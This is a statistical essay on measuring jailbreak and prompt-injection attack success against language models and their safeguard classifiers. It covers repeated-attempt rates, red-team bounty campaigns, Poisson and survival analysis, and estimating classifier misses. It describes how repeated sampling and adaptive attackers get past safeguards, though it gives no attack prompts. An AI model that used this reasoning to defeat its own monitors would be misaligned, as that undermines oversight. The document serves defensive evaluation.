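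With 392 responses, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two rates estimate different quantities, so comparing them fails the condition of conceptual coherence. This doesn't show that GCG is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful on a prompt if any of 392 attack variants succeeded, since GCG had already produced up to 500 variants per prompt.

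They also tested whether the 49 settings themselves mattered. With two versions of Llama 2, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the settings that made the model's word choice most random. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

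The table of invented safeguards shows how this can happen. At the more random settings, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average chance of success barely changed, but it was spread over more prompts, so repeated sampling succeeded on more of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues also ran a test without any jailbreak method. They sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, collected 50 responses to each with highly random sampling, and found at least one success for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues, who had published the prompts, had reported 31% for the same model with one response per prompt. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods they compared scored 88%, with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most of the others scored below 60%.

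Plain repetition therefore did about as well as the best method and better than most. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts were not clearly harmful, which makes a "success" less meaningful in both studies. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any claim that a jailbreak method works if the method got 50 tries and the unaltered prompts got one. A developer can similarly make a safeguard look stronger by testing it with fewer attempts.

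### Converting to a common number of attempts

If testers recorded the result of every attempt, they can estimate what a shorter test would have found. Suppose they made $n$ attempts at a goal and $c$ of them succeeded. Now imagine picking $k$ of those attempts at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to do this, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is therefore

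$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For two successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for five attempts is

$$1-\frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = 1-\frac{8{,}568}{15{,}504} \approx 0.45.$$

You can check this by hand. Five attempts contain no success only if both successes are among the other 15, and the chance of that is $15/20 \times 14/19$, or 0.55.

A simpler method treats the observed rate of 10% as $p$ and computes $1-(1-p)^5$, which gives 0.41. Its answers are slightly too low on average, because $p$ is an estimate and the formula is concave in $p$. The counting formula avoids this bias because it averages over every group of five attempts, each of which is a fair five-attempt test.

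The calculation has to be done separately for each goal before averaging. Suppose testers made 20 attempts at each of ten goals and had 20 successes in total. Pooling all 200 attempts gives an estimated 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, however the successes were distributed. Averaging the separate estimates for each goal gives 45% if each goal had two successes, but 10% if one goal had all 20.

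Here is an invented comparison between two safeguards. Attackers had five attempts at each of 100 goals against safeguard A and reached 45 of them. Against safeguard B, they had 20 attempts at each of 100 goals and reached 60. B looks worse until its results are converted to five attempts:

| Successes in 20 attempts | Number of goals | Estimated chance of success within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
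| 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 45% |
| 5 | 10 | 81% |
| 12 | 10 | 99.6% |

The average over the 100 goals is 32%, so B is 13 points better than A with the same number of attempts. If the two sets of goals are separate random samples from the same population, the 95% interval for B's advantage is about 1 to 25 points. Testers could also have looked only at the first five attempts at each goal, but this would throw away information and raise the standard error of B's rate to about 4.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the conversion.

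A's results can't be converted to 20 attempts in the same way, because nobody made more than five. If B's testers had published only the 60% figure, no conversion would be possible in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that such problems often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs.

Both tests must also count attempts the same way. In the browser tests reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed, because a model may never open the page that contains the attack. If a model views half the injections, counting all of them would halve its attempt-level rate without making it any more resistant.

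### More attempts than anyone made

The counting formula only works up to $k = n$. Estimates for larger $k$ require a model of how risk varies between goals, and the data may provide very little information about this. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, 20 attempts will all fail 82% of the time, so in most tests the goal would look the same as one with no risk. But an attacker who made 100 attempts would reach it 63% of the time.

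Older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show that extrapolating to more attempts can be far off. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's benchmark gave success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. An analyst who had only the first two figures and assumed equal risk for every goal would have predicted 99% for 100 attempts. Letting the risk vary between goals according to a Beta distribution can match the first two figures exactly, but it predicts about 85%, still 22 points too high.

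A model in which some goals are impossible to reach could match all three figures, but the first two don't show how many such goals there are. (Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected the benchmark's grading, and Anthropic has since retired it, so the figures no longer describe how resistant Opus 4.5 is.)

### Attackers who learn

The conversion also assumes that the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. This assumption fails when an attacker learns from failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. If such an attacker fails 18 times and then succeeds on the 19th and 20th attempts, the formula gives a 45% chance of success within five attempts, even though the first five all failed.

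Many testers move on to the next goal as soon as they succeed, so no goal has more than one success and the easiest goals have the fewest attempts. The counting formula doesn't apply to this data.

Recording which attempt first reached each goal solves both problems. Testers can then report the share of goals reached within $k$ attempts, for $k = 1, 2$, and so on, provided that every goal not reached sooner was attempted at least $k$ times. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the resulting curve describes only that attacker with that feedback, and another attacker may learn faster.

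Independence can also fail in the defender's favour. If a classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, a prompt blocked once will be blocked every time. Resending it won't help the attacker unless the model's answer varies and the classifier scores the answer. Rewriting the prompt each time will work better, but a classifier that detects the topic may still block nearly all the versions.

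### How the gap between two safeguards changes

Few developers publish results for several attempt counts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt-injection success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no evaluation of prompt injection for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic's February card gives rates for one attempt and for 200 attempts by an adaptive attacker. The extra safeguards are mainly classifiers that detect injected instructions. All the models in this table reasoned before acting.

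| Test | Systems compared | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without and with safeguards | 18.3% and 1.6% | 70% and 25% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 without and with safeguards | 17.8% and 9.7% | 78.6% and 57.1% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both without safeguards | 28.0% and 17.8% | 78.6% and 78.6% |

In the coding test, the safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of 11 for one attempt but by a factor of less than 3 for 200 attempts. In percentage points, though, the reduction grew from 17 to 45. Someone promoting the safeguards could accurately cite either the ratio at one attempt or the difference at 200.

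The formula predicts this pattern. If each attempt at any goal has a 5% chance of success against one safeguard and a 1% chance against another, the goal-level rates after 20 attempts are 64% and 18%. The ratio has fallen from 5 to 3.5, while the difference has grown from 4 points to 46. After 200 attempts, the rates are almost 100% and 87%, so the difference has shrunk to 13 points, and with enough attempts the attacker reaches every goal against both safeguards.

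Opus 4.6 had a clear advantage over Opus 4.5 on the first attempt, but by 200 attempts the two models protected the same number of scenarios. The percentages suggest that there were 14 scenarios, too few to show a real difference of a few percentage points.

Rankings can also reverse. In computer use without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning did better than Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning on one attempt (19.0% vs. 28.0%) but worse over 200 (92.9% vs. 78.6%). The second difference is probably two scenarios out of 14, so the reversal may be due to chance.

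The July card also covers other developers' models, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if every scenario were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The first two columns of rates are Anthropic's, and the last comes from the formula. Sol's rate after 15 attempts is about half of what equal risk would imply, so its one-attempt rate overstates how quickly a persistent attacker would reach new goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model's results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card.

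Anthropic notes that a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Comparing different numbers of attempts is normally unfair, but here the difference favours Sol, and attacks on it still succeeded more often. Making 14 more attempts against Sol could only widen the gap. Another weakness is that Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. That difference should also favour Sol, if it matters at all.

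### Choosing the number of attempts

The right number of attempts depends on how many an attacker could make in practice. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are targeting and risk being caught each time they try. An operator can also limit the number directly. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attempts, independently, and the operator suspends an account at the third flag. An attacker with one account has a 14% chance of getting through before the suspension, compared with 64% if allowed 20 attempts. An attacker who can open seven accounts gets 21 attempts and has a 66% chance.

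A limit on accounts does little against prompt injection through a public web page, because one hidden instruction can reach thousands of agents that belong to other users. If the attacker needs only one agent to obey, the number of attempts is the number of agents that read the page. The attempt-level rate is more useful if the attacker wants to compromise as many agents as possible, because it gives the expected share that will obey.

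When testers don't know how many attempts attackers are likely to make, they should publish the attack success rate at each number of attempts, up to the largest they tried, and the count of successes for each goal. A reader who expects attackers to make five attempts can then use the same data as one who expects 50.

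## Different amounts of red-team effort

Converting results to a common number of attempts works when testers choose the goals and log every try. Many red-team exercises don't meet these conditions. For example, a developer may offer a reward, and hundreds of people look for a way past the safeguards, some for an afternoon and others for weeks. One safeguard may then have fewer known weaknesses than another only because fewer people looked for them.

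Anthropic had this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It ran campaigns with cash rewards against four systems and asked participants for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on all of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. A technique that passed this test on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". Because some systems received far more queries than others, the paper divides vulnerabilities by queries:

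| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, reimplemented | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The counts and rates are Anthropic's. The intervals are separate arithmetic based on those counts, and so are all the tests of them below.

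### Rates and exact intervals

If testers find $k$ vulnerabilities during an exposure $E$, the event rate is $k/E$. Exposure can be a number of queries, hours or attackers. Suppose vulnerabilities turn up independently of each other and at a constant rate $\lambda$. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda E}(\lambda E)^k}{k!}.$$

The exact 95% interval contains every rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely. The exchange classifier had two vulnerabilities, so the upper end of its interval is the rate at which two or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. At that rate the expected count is 7.22, or 0.032 per thousand over 226 thousand queries. The lower end is the rate at which two or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, where the expected count is 0.24.

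The intervals are wide because there were so few events. The final system's upper limit is more than five times its observed rate and higher than the older design's observed rate.

### Testing the 2.2-fold reduction

According to the paper, red teamers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier than in the older design. (The published rates give 2.1.) An exact test of this difference takes the total of 15 vulnerabilities as given and asks how they would be divided if both systems had the same rate. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. It would have 3.7 on average, and the chance of two or fewer is

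$$\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{15}{j}(0.245)^j(0.755)^{15-j} \approx 0.25.$$

Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be much more robust than the older design or somewhat less robust.

The other comparisons are no more conclusive. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the older design, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability in it 15% of the time. If it had the same rate as the two-stage cascade, the chance would be 51%, so the red-team counts provide essentially no evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade.

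Pooling the three newer systems, which all read answers together with their prompts, helps a little. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The older design's rate is 2.3 times theirs, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.5. If the true rates were equal, the newer systems would have eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time (roughly 9% for a two-sided test). This is modest evidence that the newer approach works better, and it is weaker than it looks because nobody planned the pooling in advance.

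To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2.1-fold difference, Anthropic would need about 2.3 million queries per system, ten times as many as the exchange classifier received.

### Regression with an offset

Poisson regression gives the same comparison in a form that can include other differences between campaigns. For system $i$ with exposure $E_i$ and expected count $\mu_i$,

$$\log \mu_i = \log E_i + \alpha + \beta x_i,$$

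where $x_i$ is 1 for the older design and 0 for the exchange classifier. The term $\log E_i$ is called an offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that twice as many queries produce twice as many vulnerabilities on average. The rate ratio is $e^\beta$, which is again 2.1.

The approximate interval that standard software reports for this ratio would be 0.48 to 9.4 here. Its lower end agrees with that of the exact interval, but its upper end is only half as high, so the exact method is better for counts this small.

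An analyst can add terms to a regression for the attackers' skill, the questions or the rewards. These terms help only if those features vary within a system's results or are shared between systems. If each system has its own campaign with its own rules, no regression can separate the effect of the safeguard from the effect of the rules.

The Poisson model also assumes that one discovery doesn't make another more likely, but someone who finds one technique may quickly find three more like it. The intervals above would then be too narrow, for the same reason as with paraphrased prompts. Negative binomial regression allows for this extra variation. With results for each attacker, an analyst could also use a cluster bootstrap by attacker.

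### Whether queries are a fair denominator

Dividing the counts by the number of queries is better than comparing raw counts, but the comparison is fair only if a query represents the same amount of effort, aimed at the same task, in each campaign.

The first two campaigns are the most alike, and the main known difference is that the two systems guarded different Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this should not matter much because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. That is plausible, but nobody tested both classifiers on the same model in these campaigns.

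The rules changed more for the cascade and the final system. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and their scoring rubrics to practise with. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for techniques that worked on fewer questions. It also replaced limited API credits with access that used no credits.

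These changes could bias the rates in either direction. The practice material should help attackers. The lower rewards for partial success may discourage people from reporting a technique that works on six questions, even though that counts as a high-risk vulnerability. When queries are free, people have less reason to think before sending one. If free access doubled the number of queries without producing more discoveries, the rate would halve even though the safeguard had not improved. The exchange classifier and the cascade have almost identical rates, but they were tested under different rules, so this is weak evidence that they are equally robust.

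Another problem with the denominator is that it depends on which queries the classifier under test refuses. Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. It did this to exclude people who were using the free access for something other than red teaming, which is a sensible aim.

Suppose the same 100 people each send 5,000 queries in each of two campaigns, one against a strict classifier and one against a lenient one, and each campaign finds ten vulnerabilities. The strict classifier refuses more than 5% of queries from 60 of the people, and the lenient one does so for 40. If only those people's queries count, the strict classifier's rate is 10 in 300,000, or 0.033 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and the lenient one's is 10 in 200,000, or 0.050. The strict classifier looks a third better, even though the effort and the number of vulnerabilities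 were the same. Running one reference classifier over the logs of all the campaigns would remove this advantage, because the same standard would then determine which users count in each.

The earlier campaign by Sharma and colleagues used a similar rule, counting participants as active if they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Of 405 people invited, 183 met this threshold. A skilled attacker who was rarely blocked might not be counted as active.

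### Queries, hours and attackers

Changing the unit of exposure can change the ranking. In this invented example, each campaign found four vulnerabilities:

| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attackers | 100 | 40 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1 | 4 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100 attackers | 4 | 10 |

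The first safeguard looks better per query and per attacker, and the second looks better per hour. Attackers in the first campaign probably used scripts to send many small variations, while those in the second spent more time on each query.

Queries are easy to count once defined, but the definition affects the measured success rate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition that Gray Swan ran against 13 models. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Excluding duplicates, there were 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per try and 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per try, which is the better choice because participants already had some reason to expect the attacks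 they submitted to work.

Hours are closer to what most people mean by effort, but they are harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues divided their usage logs into short blocks of time and counted a participant as working in any block with at least one query. They chose the block length to fit the hours that 69 participants reported. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they note that people may overstate their hours. An hourly discovery rate based on this estimate could be off by half or more, even before accounting for chance in the number of discoveries.

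In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final system received an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, at an average of 114 queries an hour, which suggests that some of the queries were automated. For automated attacks, hours mostly measure the speed of the software. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports distinct, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time under a fixed query budget. If two attacking programs found the same vulnerabilities with the same queries, but one ran twice as fast, its discovery rate would be twice as high.

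Measuring effort in hours or queries gives a novice's work the same weight as an expert's. In Gray Swan's competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of these families each came from a single person. Without those four people, the attack success rates for some models might have been noticeably lower.

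Participants in the reward programme for Anthropic's two-stage cascade made 569,000 queries and found no technique that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A low success rate among one group of attackers therefore doesn't show that a better-equipped group would fail.

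The share of attackers who succeed is easy to understand. The attacker is also the natural unit for statistical analysis, because different people's results are more nearly independent than one person's successive queries. But the share depends on how long each attacker keeps trying, so testers need to record that time too.

### Time to first failure

Some evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), report how long it took to find the first successful attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. According to a summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

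If each time represents one discovery and discoveries come at a constant rate, the 40-fold increase has a 95% interval from just above 1-fold to about 1,600-fold, because a single waiting time contains very little information about a rate. Expert searches may vary less than this model assumes, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. AISI's experts also had six more months to improve before testing the newer model, which would make it look weaker than if they had tested it with their earlier skills.

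Average discovery times usually leave out the testers who failed, which makes vulnerabilities look easier to find. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, but counting all testing time gives 1,736 hours per vulnerability, nearly 60 times as long.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the 30 hours as evidence of robustness because it is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries. If discovery times for every system followed the same exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the shortest of 13 times would average 2.3 hours, while a single time would average 30. Fewer discoveries may reflect a stronger safeguard or a smaller campaign. According to the paper's appendix, metrics other than the discovery rate depend much more on the volume of red teaming.

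Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, can include attackers who never succeeded. Their results are "censored", meaning that testers know only that success would have taken longer than the time the attacker worked. Suppose ten attackers may each work for up to 40 hours. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours. Two give up after 15 hours, and the other five use all 40 hours without success.

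The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies the chances of getting past each success. At 10 hours, all ten attackers are still working and one succeeds, so the safeguard holds with probability 9/10. At 20 hours, seven are still working, and at 30 hours, six. The estimated chance that the safeguard holds for 40 hours against one attacker is

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{5}{6} \approx 0.64,$$

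so 36% of attackers would succeed within 40 hours. Dividing three successes by ten attackers gives 30%, which is too low because two of the ten never had their full 40 hours. The method does assume that the people who gave up had the same prospects as those who continued. If they left because they were getting nowhere, 36% is too high.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to automated red teaming of AI agents. For each harmful task, the attacking system tries up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and stops at the first success. The paper plots the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded by each strategy, and sums this share over the ten strategies into a single score. If the attacker succeeds on half of the tasks with the first strategy and never succeeds on the rest, the score is 5. If it succeeds on the same half only with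 the tenth strategy, the score is 0.5. The attacker's success rate after ten strategies is 50% in both cases, but the second agent is much harder to break.

Talokar and colleagues also use a Cox model, which compares hazards. A hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Their model gives each harmful task its own baseline, so an easy task is never compared with a hard one, and estimates how far a factor such as the attack language multiplies the hazard. It assumes that this multiplier stays the same throughout the test, which would be false for a safeguard that resists well at first but fails easily once attackers discover its weak point.

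### When attackers learn

The rate may rise or fall, although it is convenient to assume that it is constant. In classical models of software testing, the rate falls because testers find new flaws in proportion to the number still undiscovered, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) explains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that red teamers may also lose interest and stop looking for new attacks. The rate may rise because attackers learn how a safeguard behaves and share or reuse what works.

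Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, which gives some support for a constant rate over the whole competition. But several models had a stretch in which successes came faster, and for two this coincided with the discovery of a widely reusable attack. The competition also counted repeated uses of a technique as separate successes. In a campaign that counts only distinct techniques, the rate might well fall as attackers exhaust the easier ones.

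If the discovery rate changes during a campaign, the comparison depends on the size of the campaigns as well as the safeguards. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 queries. At a constant rate, they would have found about 4.2 in the first 226,000, the number of queries the exchange classifier received. If discoveries grew with the square root of the number of queries, they would have found 7.4, and the two found in the exchange classifier would be a 3.7-fold reduction. If discoveries grew with the number of queries to the power 1.5, they would have found 2.4, and the reduction would be only 1.2-fold. Anthropic could use the date of each discovery to check which pattern is closest.

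How the hours are divided between people matters too. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) extends the formula for repeated attempts, $(1-p)^k$, to chances that change from round to round. If testers have at least a chance $q_t$ of resolving a weakness in round $t$, the probability that it remains after all the rounds is at most $\prod_t (1-q_t)$. The same product gives the probability that an attacker fails to find the weakness, if $q_t$ is the chance of finding it in hour $t$. Suppose this chance is 0.02% in an attacker's first hour and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each further hour. One person working for 100 hours has a 64% chance of finding the weakness. If five people split the 100 hours equally and work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds it is only 19%. This calculation ignores that different people may have different ideas,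 so five attackers could do better than one.

Because attackers learn, the order in which safeguards are tested also affects the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models, notes that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had been practising on the other models for weeks.

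### Assigning the same attackers at random

It is best to equalise effort before the test rather than adjust for it afterwards. Testers would recruit one pool of attackers, group them by experience and randomly assign the attackers in each group to safeguards. Every attacker would get the same hours, query limit, questions, rewards and type of access, and both safeguards would protect the same model. Random assignment balances skill on average, including skill that nobody knows how to measure. Testers could then compare the share of attackers who succeed against each safeguard within the time and query limits.

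Having everyone attack both safeguards, with half starting on each, gets more data from each person, but the effect of practice may not cancel out, because attackers may learn more from one safeguard than from the other. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the tested attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. People who start with the stronger safeguard may therefore gain an advantage against the weaker one, while those who start with the weaker one may learn little that helps later. This would make the difference between the safeguards look larger than it is. Comparing only each person's first safeguard avoids this bias but discards half of the data.

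*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the random design with human attackers. Its experiment was an online game in which players tried to get a language model to reveal a password. The game randomly assigned each player to one of three models and one of three kinds of application, and randomised the order of three intermediate defences. Over about five weeks, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The main security measure is the share of attackers who fail to get the password.

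Budgets were not equal, though, because players could stop whenever they liked. They also had to beat an easier level before they reached the randomised defences. That level was slightly harder with one of the models, so the players who got past it may have been more skilled than those who did so with the other models. Pfister and colleagues therefore compare models only by how much security each defence adds to the easier level. They also caution against general conclusions about which type of defence is best, because they put more work into some defences than others.

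Gray Swan's competition randomised less. It hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so the default model was effectively random, but participants could switch freely. Most models drew 130 to 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the attack success rate. This makes it less likely that uneven attention explains the large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The evidence is weaker for models whose rates are close together.

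Automated attackers make it easy to equalize budgets, as in the tests by Talokar and colleagues, where every agent faced the same limits on strategies and turns. But they may miss attacks that a skilled person would find. Pfister and colleagues argue that producing diverse attacks automatically is still difficult.

The main obstacle to a randomised trial with skilled people is the amount of work required. If 30% of attackers can break the old safeguard within 40 hours and 15% can break the new one, testers need about 120 attackers per safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is around 9,500 hours of work, twice the estimated total for Sharma and colleagues' whole campaign. A smaller trial could still detect a very large improvement. For smaller improvements, developers will probably have to rely on rates from separate campaigns. They should publish the discoveries,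 queries and hours for each attacker so that others can check how much the choice of denominator matters.

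## Misses nobody saw and labels that are wrong

Red teamers know which of their prompts were meant to cause harm, so they can count the ones the classifier missed. An operator watching live traffic usually doesn't know this and so can't count the misses.

If reviewers check only the cases a classifier flagged, its catch rate and false-positive rate will both appear to be 100%, because every harmful case they find is a catch and every harmless one is a false alarm. Both figures are meaningless, and calculating a real catch rate requires an estimate of how many harmful cases the classifier missed.

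### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a heart scan whose result can affect whether a patient gets the definitive test for coronary artery disease. Among patients who had both tests, the scan seemed to detect 98% of cases but correctly identify only 13% of healthy people. After correction for the bias, the figures were 65% and 67%.

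The correction, by Begg and Greenes, takes the share of diseased patients among the verified positives and applies it to all the positives, then does the same for the negatives. Suppose a classifier screens a million exchanges and flags 1,000. Reviewers check all of those, plus a random sample of 2,000 unflagged ones:

| | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful among those reviewed | Estimated harmful in total |
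|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 999,000 | 2,000 | 1 | about 500 |

The classifier caught 600 of the 601 harmful exchanges that reviewers saw, so its uncorrected catch rate is 99.8%. The correction lowers the estimated catch rate to 600/1,100, or 55%, and the false-positive rate from 17% to 0.04%.

The correction assumes that the reviewed exchanges are typical of their group. A random sample guarantees this on average, but a sample of exchanges that users complained about would contain too many misses.

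Even with a random sample, the estimate depends on a single harmful exchange. The estimated catch rate would have been 38% if reviewers had found two and 100% if they had found none. The exact 95% interval for one case in 2,000 runs from 0.0013% to 0.28%, or between 13 and 2,800 misses, so the catch rate could be from about 18% to 98%.

Some studies sample the whole stream instead. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured precision on flagged posts and the catch rate on a random sample of all posts. Sampling the whole stream is also unbiased, but in the example a sample of 2,000 exchanges would contain only about two harmful ones, caught or missed. An operator who already knows that the classifier caught 600 should use that number and review only unflagged exchanges.

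A related bias appears when flagged and unflagged cases get different kinds of review. In a study of lung scans that Pavlou and colleagues discuss, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, and doctors only followed the other 74 for a year. These scans were right 91% of the time without the 74 patients and 96% with them. An operator who has experts review the flagged exchanges and a cheap model check the others will have the same problem, because the cheap model may miss the same harm that the classifier missed.

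### Sampling by classifier score

A larger random sample narrows the interval, but slowly. Reviewers would have to label about 192,000 unflagged exchanges to estimate a miss rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value. That would narrow the estimated catch rate to a range of about 50% to 60%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) propose a cheaper method in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. They argue for reporting precision and the catch rate, because literal accuracy can look high when harm is rare.

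Their method divides the unflagged items into bins by a classifier's score, and people label a random sample from each bin. If bin $h$ contains $N_h$ items and a share $\hat p_h$ of its sample is harmful, then

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_h N_h\,\hat p_h.$$

For a given number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each bin's share is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. Since $p_h$ is unknown beforehand, Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in every bin and use the results to allocate the remaining labels.

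Suppose the operator in the example can review 20,000 unflagged exchanges. A simple random sample might include ten harmful ones, and the interval for the catch rate would run from about 40% to 71%. Now suppose reviewers instead check 5,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges and 15,000 of the remaining 979,000. If they find 120 harmful exchanges in the first group, which implies 480 misses in that group, and none in the second, the interval is roughly 43% to 60%, about half as wide.

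Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring bin, which could still contain about 240 misses even if 15,000 reviews there found none. With only 2,000 reviews, scores would help much less, because the bin could still contain about 1,800 misses even if all 2,000 reviews went there and found none.

The method works even with a poor classifier. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because people decide what counts as harmful. However, every bin must be randomly sampled. Skipping the lowest-scoring bin to save effort would leave out the misses that least resemble the harmful content the classifier detects.

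In simulations, the best version of the method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. When Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks on six Reddit forums, it reduced the number by 15% to 42%. They estimated that moderators had removed at most 9.9% of personal attacks on r/politics (interval 9.2% to 10.7%) and at most 83.6% on r/legaladvice (81.4% to 86.0%).

These are upper limits because the text of removed comments was not fully available, so Wei and colleagues counted every removed comment as a personal attack. This assumption matters most on r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten removed comments there was a personal attack, the catch rate would be about a third. The published intervals are narrow because they cover only sampling error, not the uncertainty from this assumption.

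### A ceiling from user reports

Operators may also learn of misses from user reports. These are a poor basis for estimating the total, since people report some kinds of harm far more often than others, but they set a minimum. If reviewers confirm 150 reports of harmful exchanges that the classifier let through, it missed at least 150.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, turn this minimum into an upper limit on the catch rate, or recall. Let $T$ be the number of correct catches, $C$ the number of confirmed reports, and $\delta$ the largest share of those reports that might not be genuine misses. Then

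$$\text{recall} \le \frac{T}{T+(1-\delta)C}.$$

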